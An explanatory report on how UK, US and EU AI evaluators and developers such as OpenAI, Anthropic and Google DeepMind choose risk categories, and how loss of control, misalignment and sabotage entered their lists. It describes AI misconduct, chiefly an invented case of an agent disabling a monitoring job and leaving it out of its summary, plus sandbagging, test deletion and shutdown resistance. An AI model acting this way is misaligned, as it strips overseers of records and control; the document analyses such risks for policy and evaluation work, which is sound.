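# How governments choose which AI risks to evaluate, and how misalignment and sabotage came onto their lists

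## What do government AI evaluators do, and what is a risk category?

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models for the serious harm they could do. Most of its work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which come from a small number of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, which it may run before or after the model's release.

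A general-purpose model can cause harm, or help someone cause it, in more ways than any team could test, so evaluators work from lists of risk categories. A risk category is a named class of harm, such as "cyber" or "loss of control", that an evaluator tests for by choice or because ministers or a law instruct it to. Most early lists focused mainly on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Since 2023 some governments have added dangers that arise from what the model itself does, but whether those belong on an official list is still disputed.

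### The main public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the matter then came up in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

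Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Department of Commerce, it was known as CAISI until autumn 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million for 2026 by counting half of a two-year government loan, and notes that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the center.

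CAISI leads unclassified evaluations. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, created a separate classified assessment of advanced cyber capabilities. The government asks participating developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch an error.

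The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). By contrast, the evaluator with more than 100 technical staff has to ask for access to models. The AI Office may lack the people to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's projected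 staffing and budget inadequate.

### One evaluation, from access to report

AISI's work on Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows roughly how the sequence goes. Access depends on the developer's consent. A minister later told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

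The AI Security Institute (AISI) already had tests it could give Mythos Preview, because cyber misuse was one of its research areas and it had been setting the same kinds of task to successive models. Some were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test single skills, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

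In further testing in May, after the first report, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The AI Security Institute noted that no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. Officials can compare these scores across models, although the scores do not directly measure how much damage a model could do at a real company.

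Within days of the April result, ministers cited it in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They reported that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed, and had estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and to sign up to the National Cyber Security Centre's free warning service.

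The list of risks shaped each of these steps, starting with staffing. AISI hires by category. In August 2026, AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) advertised for a manager of a team named after two of the institute's risk areas. Funding is also allocated by category. The October package that promised AISI £120 million also set aside £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

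In the United States a shorter list has led to a narrower set of tests. CAISSI focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. In October Scale AI published DualChem, which it developed with the center. It contains 600 expert-written questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, the best reached about 67 per cent, and they mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A month later, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the agency opened a consultation on draft guidance for measuring "uplift",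 the help that a model adds to what a user already knows.

A test for sabotage by a model would need different specialists and a different design. None of the three risks that NIST names requires such a test, but NIST introduces them with "such as", so there may be others. The center has also published research on cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

AISI's longer list includes alignment and control, and in November 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about its concerns in these areas. It said it believed, while "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read that sentence to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's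 *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI's statement is an expert judgement about a trend, which is weaker evidence than a success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

Even a finding in a listed category can have little effect on government decisions. The American center seems to have tested Mythos days before the model went offline under US export controls, but Transformer judges that the center's evaluations had little influence on what the administration did.

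### Misuse, misalignment and the rest

In a 2025 letter about AISI, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, distinguished between dangers from malicious actors who misuse AI models and dangers from "the models themselves". Most of the vocabulary in this field is based on that distinction.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool. For example, a chemist who gets a chatbot's help to make a nerve agent has misused it, even though the chatbot did what its user wanted. Misalignment is when a model pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. The term covers minor failures as well as serious ones, so a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is misaligned in this sense.

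Sabotage by a model is covert or unauthorised damage to work, systems or oversight. Scheming is when a model hides its aims or abilities from its overseers in order to pursue those aims. It is the hardest of these terms to apply because it depends on why the model hid something as well as what it did. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Scheming could cause it, but so could carelessness, for instance if an organisation handed over so much work to AI that nobody there still knew how to take it back.

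"Sabotage" has an older meaning in security policy that is easy to confuse with the newer one. In the older sense, a hostile state or a disloyal employee does the damage. NIST does not use the word, but it gives CAISI the closely related task of looking for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden weakness or instruction that somebody planted. The model may carry out the harmful act, but the person who planted the backdoor planned it. In the newer sense, the damaging conduct emerged from training or from how the model went about its task, without anyone planning it.

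Evaluators also distinguish capability, which is what a model can do when a tester pushes it, from propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. AISI's research questions cover both. Under "autonomy" it asks how capable AI systems are of copying themselves and evading attempts to control them, and under "alignment" it asks how reliably they behave as intended. Capability and the strength of the safeguards matter most for misuse, since the human attacker supplies the intention. Evaluating misalignment requires measuring both capability and propensity, because a model that could disable its own monitoring but never does so presents a different problem from one that often tries and fails.

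### Four kinds of official list

An evaluator's list of risks determines what a public body's own staff work on. Examples include NIST's description of CAISI and AISI's research areas. Neither imposes a duty on companies. CAISI's responsibilities are also not set by statute, so an administration can change them without Congress's approval.

A list for developers sets out the risks they must assess and reduce. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of what providers of the most advanced models must address: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) incidents, harmful manipulation, and dangers to fundamental rights. The Commission notes that the AI Office can run its own evaluations, but the continuing duty falls on the provider.

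Incident lists apply after the event. They define what a company must report to an authority, and usually how fast. Either an outcome, such as a death or a large financial loss, or conduct, such as a model's evasion of its safeguards, may trigger a report. A regulator whose list contains only outcomes will receive few reports of near misses.

A national risk register is a government's list of emergencies it should prepare for, usually with estimates of their likelihood and impact. Its entries are events, such as a pandemic or the failure of the electricity grid, and it is written for the departments and emergency services that would have to respond. The Straits Times also reports the National Cyber Security Centre's advice that Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, which similarly treats AI risk as an event to prepare for. Planners need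 to know what would stop working and for how long much more than they need to know which model was involved.

People who argue about whether a government "recognises" loss of control often have different lists in mind. A government can legally require developers to address a risk that isn't on its risk register, or list a risk there without requiring developers to address it.

### An invented case

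Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a model that acts on computers through software tools) to make a slow billing program run faster. The agent finds that a monitoring job, which records what every automated process does, uses a tenth of the processor's time. It disables the job and the program speeds up, but in its summary for the engineers, the agent mentions only tidier code. Nobody notices for a week. No one is harmed and the company loses no money.

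This is misalignment, because neither the developer nor the user intended the agent to use those means. It is not misuse, because the request was innocent. It also meets the definition of sabotage by a model, because the agent damaged oversight without permission and concealed the damage. Someone who thinks sabotage requires a wish to do harm will object to the word. Calling it scheming would require evidence that the agent hid the change to protect an aim of its own. The agent may instead have acted this way because training had rewarded fast programs and pleasing summaries. People have not lost control, because the engineers can restart the job and switch the agent off, although for a week they lacked the records they needed to know that they should.

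The official lists would treat the same week quite differently.

| Kind of list | How it would class the case |
|---|---|
| Evaluator's list, UK | AISI's alignment and control areas both cover it directly. |
| Evaluator's list, US | No named risk fits. CAISSI could study the skill involved under cybersecurity. If the model came from an adversary country, the task on covert behaviour would cover it. |
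| Developer's list, EU | For a provider of one of the most advanced models, it is evidence to weigh under loss of control. A single episode at one customer is far from large-scale harm. |
| Incident list | A list of outcomes leaves it out, since nobody suffered injury or loss. A list that includes deception of overseers or interference with monitoring could bring it in. |
| National risk register | It does not appear. If the same act had stopped hospital payments across a region, the register would deal with the stoppage. |

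If a disgruntled employee had secretly instructed the agent to switch off the monitoring and keep quiet about it, the disabled job and the misleading summary would look the same, but the case would be misuse, and sabotage in the older sense. Investigators could tell the two cases apart only from a record of the agent's instructions, which is one reason logs matter so much to this kind of work.

An evaluator could test for the original behaviour in two ways. A capability test orders the agent to disable the monitor without detection and checks whether it succeeds. A propensity test sets the innocent task many times and counts how often the agent disables the monitor anyway. If the true rate is one run in 1,000 and the runs are independent, an evaluator who makes 200 runs has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no cases (0.999 to the power of 200 is roughly 0.82). A company that runs such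 agents 50,000 times a day would get about 50 cases daily. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way under test as at work, but an agent that recognises the test may behave differently.

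## What criteria decide whether a risk goes on an official list?

If an AI agent disables its monitoring 50 times a day but nobody has died, officials who count deaths would leave sabotage off their list. They might include it if they instead considered whether the same conduct could lead to something much worse.

Public bodies and companies publish largely overlapping criteria. They ask how bad the harm could be, whether anyone can describe a believable chain of events that leads to it, and what evidence supports that chain. They consider whether a test can measure the danger, how much AI adds to existing dangers, and whether anyone could undo the harm. Governments also ask whether the state knows things that companies don't, such as how to build a nuclear weapon. Organizations differ mainly in which criteria they make compulsory and how much evidence they require.

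### The EU's test for a systemic risk

The most formal published test for listing a risk is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can voluntarily sign and follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. When the chapter appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

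The test starts from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act, which the Code's drafters broke down into three "essential characteristics":

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. This can come from a model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
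- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, the network of businesses that build on a model and sell or use the results.

A risk can qualify before it causes any harm, because foreseeable effects count as well as actual ones. The condition about high-impact capabilities is harder to meet. If a small model from three years ago could do the same damage, the risk is arguably not specific to advanced models, however serious it is.

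A company that signs the Code must always assess four risks that the drafters specified, including loss of control, and must also search for others. It starts by listing risks that the model might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to privacy and animal welfare. The company must consider serious incidents and near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, as well as relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. The billing agent that switched off its monitoring could be relevant even though it caused no loss.

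The company then examines the nature of each risk on its list. Besides the essential characteristics, it considers six "contributing" ones. Two are whether the risk increases with a model's capabilities and whether it increases with the number of people the model reaches. The other four are whether harm could arrive faster than anyone could respond, could set off further harms, would be difficult or impossible to reverse, and could be caused disproportionately by a few people or events. The Code does not weight these characteristics or set a minimum number, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same risk.

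Finally, the company looks at where the risk could come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities as possible sources, including offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight. It also lists ten propensities, including "misalignment with human intent" and harmful resistance to having goals modified. Another 13 entries cover affordances (what a model's tools and permissions allow it to do) and other circumstances, such as how closely people supervise it. The billing agent had sources of all three kinds. It was able to hide what it had done (a capability), it tended to use means that its user had not intended (a propensity), and it had permission to stop the monitoring job (an affordance).

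In this scheme, misalignment is a cause of risk, and loss of control is a risk it may produce. The appendix has no separate entry for sabotage, but the Code lists deception and resistance to goal modification among the possible routes to loss of control, so a company could hardly assess that risk without considering sabotage. The glossary comes closer to treating a model as a saboteur, because its definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by AI models as well as by disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

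A risk can be included even when the evidence for it is thin. Signatories accept the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and agree to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. They are to read unclear parts of the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm. This approach makes it much easier to include a risk like sabotage, for which trends may be more informative than the record of past damage.

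### Likelihood and impact in the UK's National Risk Register

The UK's National Risk Register uses numbers, while the EU Code relies mainly on descriptions. The register is the public version of the government's internal National Security Risk Assessment, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The latest edition, published in July, contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

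The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition describes how each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which is responsible for assessing it. The owner writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires the scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and to rest on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. If every owner follows this rule, the government avoids comparing the best case for floods with the worst case for terrorism. An owner can include an event that has never happened if there is other evidence for it.

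The government then places the scenario on a grid of likelihood and impact. Likelihood has five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent. These cover a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. Impact is scored from minor to catastrophic, based on the most severe consequences for human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Experts from industry, universities, charities and local bodies challenge the results, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

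The method can be applied even to "Disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has identified. The government rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 per cent. There have been enough pandemics to support an estimate, but sabotage by a model has no comparable history.

AI mostly falls outside this grid. The government separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes as long-term challenges that pose "a sustained threat to our way of life". It counts the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a different method. Owners of acute risks must still show how AI could cause or worsen those events, for example by automating cyberattacks. According to Hansard, Cabinet Office minister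 Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also keeps an AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

The method can be used to assess misaligned agents as a national threat. In Australia, 64 experts in AI and governance used it to assess five threats from general-purpose AI, one of which was unreliable actions by AI agents. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) reports their conclusion that general-purpose AI poses national-security risks and that existing measures are inadequate. Because the exercise depended on expert judgement, it is better evidence that a government could score such a risk than of what the score should be.

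### OpenAI's conditions for a tracked category

Companies keep lists too, and OpenAI has published its entry conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the closest attention for "tracked" categories, which the company measures for each new model or deployment that the framework covers. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
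|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm. |
| Severe | The harm could be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. |
| Net new | Nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using older tools, such as those available in 2021. |
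| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent or repair it. |

Three categories met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI labeled five others "research" categories and promised to develop threat models and tests for them. One was nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four covered things a model might do by itself: act without direction over long periods, replicate and resist shutdown, perform differently in safety tests than in real use (sandbagging), or undermine its safeguards. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in the code meant to restrain the model, which is very close to sabotage as defined here.

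OpenAI gave two reasons for not tracking these risks. Some needed more work before anyone could measure them rigorously, and others would not cause severe harm directly but could weaken the protections against tracked risks. OpenAI had previously grouped self-improvement with replication and long-range autonomy under "model autonomy". It made self-improvement a separate tracked risk because it thought AI research could plausibly accelerate in a way that was hard to track, and that this danger was new and might be impossible to remedy. Self-improvement also needed different tests from the other two. OpenAI thought the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough.

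Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense for a company that has to decide whether to release a model next week. It is a worse guide for funding research, because a danger that nobody has learned to test may stay off the list that attracts the most testing. This is a particular problem for sabotage, since a model that can deceive its evaluators may also distort the measurements needed to put deception on the list. OpenAI proposes to respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

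Several outside experts praised the clearer categories and the attention to replication and evasion of safeguards, while others, including Steven Adler, raised concerns, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that cybersecurity was the only tracked category whose thresholds triggered safeguards against misalignment. A "High" rating for biological capabilities triggered safeguards against human misuse instead. OpenAI did suggest, as a potential response, requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model rated high in any tracked category could also act autonomously for long periods.

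As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the framework, although it has said that the framework will change. In May it published a second document for legal purposes and stated that the 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it described the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of two developments that had exposed growing risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework and called for an approach that "extends beyond" it. Two weeks later the company still used the existing thresholds to rate its Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models used internally.

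OpenAI has two lists of risks for the same kind of model, and much of the difference between them comes from who wrote the criteria. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU law, includes loss of control and harmful manipulation as full categories. A year earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The legal document uses a lower bar, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Its second tier for loss of control describes a model that can insert hidden flaws that survive expert review, although OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory".

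### Knowledge that only governments have

OpenAI considers nuclear risks potentially more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority in its research, but it left them off its list of tracked risks. The expertise needed to make a working nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI concluded that nobody could fully study the danger outside a classified setting. For a government with weapons laboratories and cleared staff, the same secrecy is a strong reason to do the testing itself.

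The argument is weaker for sabotage, because the companies that run AI agents hold the most useful evidence about what the agents do when left to work. OpenAI, for instance, monitors tool use, available reasoning and whole sequences of activity for signs of unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. A government evaluator would have to get such records from the developer. But an evaluator that gets them from several developers can compare companies, which no developer could do alone, and it has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

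### Four risks under the same criteria

The ratings below are illustrative judgements, not official government scores. "Severe" means mass casualties or very large economic loss, except where the table mentions rights.

| | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Sabotage by a model | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible severe harm** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but people dispute how likely it is | Severe for rights, rarely for lives |
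| **Severe harm already demonstrated** | No publicly known AI-enabled case | Yes for cyberattacks; AI's share is harder to establish | No; smaller unauthorised acts have occurred | Yes for automated decisions; harder to trace to one frontier model |
| **Measurable before release** | Partly, through questions and laboratory tasks | Fairly well, in simulated networks | Poorly if the model recognises the test | Partly; results depend on how customers use it |
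| **What AI adds** | Expert help for novices | Speed and scale | A new actor | The same bias in many decisions at once |
| **Reversible** | No | Often, at a cost | Depends how long it stays hidden | Partly, through compensation |
| **Government-only knowledge** | A lot | Some | Little | Little |
| **EU Code** | Always assessed | Always assessed | Part of loss of control | Considered case by case |
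| **OpenAI, 2025** | Tracked | Tracked | Research | Would fail on severity |

Discrimination is unlikely to qualify under OpenAI's test, which requires sudden or irreparable harm on a huge scale. It is more likely to qualify under the EU's rules, because the definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights and the Code names discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. A company could still argue that weaker models discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. The counter-argument is that an advanced model may reach far more employers, banks and public offices, and reach is also part of the EU definition.

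Which risks qualify depends on whether a government body requires severe harm to be plausible or demonstrated. Biological misuse, cyberattack and sabotage all qualify if a plausible route to severe harm is enough. If the body requires evidence that AI has already caused severe harm, biological misuse and sabotage drop out, and cyberattack stays only if investigators can show that AI made a serious difference. Under this standard, discrimination has a stronger claim than biological misuse or sabotage if the body counts violations of rights as severe harm.

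Few governments would accept a list without biological weapons, so officials who ask for a risk to be demonstrated usually need to mean something weaker than actual harm, such as a demonstrated capability. NIST's description of the American center's work as addressing "demonstrable risks" allows this reading, since a risk can be demonstrable before anyone has suffered from it. The center's chemistry questions and AISI's simulated network attacks both provide evidence of capability without anyone being harmed. A controlled test in which a model disables its monitoring and hides the fact would provide the same kind of evidence about sabotage. Anyone who wants to list biological misuse but omit sabotage needs another reason, for example that tests for sabotage are less reliable or that the likely damage is smaller.

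OpenAI accepts that waiting for new dangers to cause harm is unsafe, and that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized". But an inventive person can construct a plausible route to almost any disaster, so the other criteria have to narrow the list. The British method excludes extreme scenarios, the EU ties the risk to advanced capabilities, and OpenAI requires a measurable threat that older tools could not produce.

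### An invented calculation

Very different risks can have the same expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that biological misuse has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing £500 billion of damage, a major cyberattack has a 10 per cent chance of causing £5 billion, and sabotage by a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing £100 billion. Suppose also that discrimination is almost certain to cost its victims £500 million every year. The expected loss is £500 million a year in each case, so an official could not use it to choose between them.

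Now suppose that a £10 million testing programme would reduce the chance of sabotage by a tenth. At the central estimate, it would prevent £50 million of expected loss a year, which is a good return. But experts might reasonably put the annual chance of sabotage anywhere between 0.01 and 2 per cent, so the expected loss prevented could be as low as £1 million or as high as £200 million. Whether the programme is worth its cost therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of sabotage, which nobody knows.

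This uncertainty is wide enough to span three of the National Risk Register's bands. If the government scored sabotage as an acute, non-malicious risk, the central estimate would be a chance of about 2.5 per cent over five years, in the middle band. The low estimate, 0.05 per cent, would fall in the lowest band, and the high estimate, 9.6 per cent, in the second highest. If officials instead treated a deceptive model as a malicious actor, they would use a two-year period, and the central estimate would drop to just under 1 per cent, one band lower, even though the danger would be the same.

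Expected loss is also the same for a £500 billion disaster once in a thousand years as for a £5 billion loss every decade, although a country can recover from the smaller loss and might never recover fully from the larger one. It does not show who bears the loss, which matters for discrimination because the same people may lose repeatedly and have legal rights that officials cannot trade against savings elsewhere. Estimating it separately for each of the four risks also misses the links between them. A model that sabotages safeguards could make biological misuse and cyberattacks more likely, so OpenAI monitored such behaviour even when it would not cause severe harm directly.

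The calculation also assumes that the government's tests add something to what developers already do. If developers already run equivalent tests and act on the results, the government's tests prevent much less than a tenth of the risk. If nobody runs them, the first results could be worth more than the calculation suggests, because they would narrow the range of estimates and help officials decide whether to spend more.

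### When the reasons are not public

Even the EU Code does not show how its criteria led to its list. The drafters state that they considered the types, nature and sources of risk, as well as international approaches, before they specified the four compulsory risks, but the appendix contains no scores or explanations for the individual choices. A reader can work out why discrimination might not meet the criteria, but cannot see how the drafters compared it with harmful manipulation, which they included. The British register is incomplete in a different way, because the government does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive risks.

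The American criterion of "demonstrable risks" does not specify who has to demonstrate the risk, by what kind of test or to what standard. Part of the explanation for the center's priorities therefore has to come from its mandate. Ministers' letters, such as Peter Kyle's, similarly help explain priorities in Britain. These documents show what politicians wanted an evaluator to do, but they rarely record which risks officials considered and rejected.

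The timing of a change can suggest why it was made. If officials add a risk to a list soon after a striking test result, evidence is a likely reason. If they remove it within weeks of a new minister's arrival, politics is a likely reason. Neither inference is secure, because officials may have been preparing the change for months based on advice that nobody outside government has seen.

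## When did officials and developers first name loss of control, misalignment and sabotage?

British officials were using the phrase "loss of control" by the autumn of 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union used the word "misalignment" in a joint statement in May 2024. The newer sense of "sabotage" entered the debate through the developer Anthropic, which published tests for it in October 2024. The underlying worry is much older, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review commissioned by governments, traces it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

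### Bletchley, November 2023

Before hosting the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies. Its accompanying paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, gave "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as examples of the risks the summit would discuss.

The governments at the summit agreed on more cautious wording. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, warned of possible deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Such control problems could range from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system nobody can shut down. The declaration also treats poor alignment as the cause of control problems,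 much as the EU's Code of Practice later did.

Sabotage by a model fits this wording awkwardly. It belongs with the "unintended" issues because no person intends it, but unlike an ordinary fault, such as failing brakes in a car, it can involve the model hiding what it has done.

The Declaration's signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, the core subjects of most early lists. They also allowed each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. A government could therefore sign the Declaration without telling its evaluators to test for control problems.

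### Seoul, May 2024

The next summit, in Seoul, produced two texts on consecutive days, and they treat these risks very differently.

On 22 May 2024, ministers issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, which gave two main examples of severe risk. One was help with chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", which could involve getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The ministers also acknowledged the need to prevent "the misuse or misalignment" of models that can act with a high degree of independence.

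This wording was much more useful to evaluators than Bletchley's, because they can test for each of these behaviours. China signed at Bletchley but is not listed among the Seoul statement's signatories. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the statement as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds, and gave evasion of human oversight as an example of what those thresholds might cover.

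The day before, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which does not mention loss of control, misalignment or sabotage. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which "severe risks" would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could choose which severe risks to include, although they agreed to take input from their home governments "as appropriate".

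The UK government's press release gave "misuse of technology by bad actors" as an example of the risks that companies would measure. The commitments come closest to sabotage in a promise to invest in protection against insider threats, so that nobody steals unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That promise is much closer to the older sense of sabotage, which is carried out by people rather than by AI.

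### Anthropic's tests for sabotage

In October 2024 Anthropic's researchers published evaluations of whether its models could secretly undermine the people responsible for them. They examined four kinds of harm:

- A model steers someone towards a bad decision while appearing to help.
- A model plants subtle faults in software.
- A model hides a dangerous ability from the people who are testing for it.
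- A model that a company uses to monitor another AI system gives misleading judgements about it.

These tests mainly measured capability rather than propensity. The researchers directed the models to behave harmfully and examined whether they could do so without arousing suspicion. They concluded that minimal precautions were enough for the models they tested, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They expected to need more realistic tests and stronger precautions as models improved.

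Anthropic's sabotage risk reports address the broader question of how likely a particular model's own misaligned actions are to contribute to a catastrophe. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, published in October 2025, Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that its limited abilities and the company's monitoring would make it hard for the model to pursue such goals unnoticed. Anthropic also examined specific ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as weakening safety research or corrupting the training of its successors. It judged the overall risk to be very low but not zero.

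An internal Anthropic team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both reviewed the pilot. METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning. Outside review is a stronger check than a company's word alone, although the reviewer still depends on the developer for much of the evidence. Anthropic published another report in February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, and again judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

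Anthropic did this early work without making sabotage a main risk category in its main safety policy. The table of company frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research as the categories covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, with cyber operations under assessment. The policy addressed misalignment under autonomous AI research. If a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic would have to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals.

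### Google DeepMind's misalignment category

Google DeepMind explicitly added misalignment to its list of risks. It has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates them as follows.

| Version | Treatment of misalignment |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | The framework mainly addresses misuse. |
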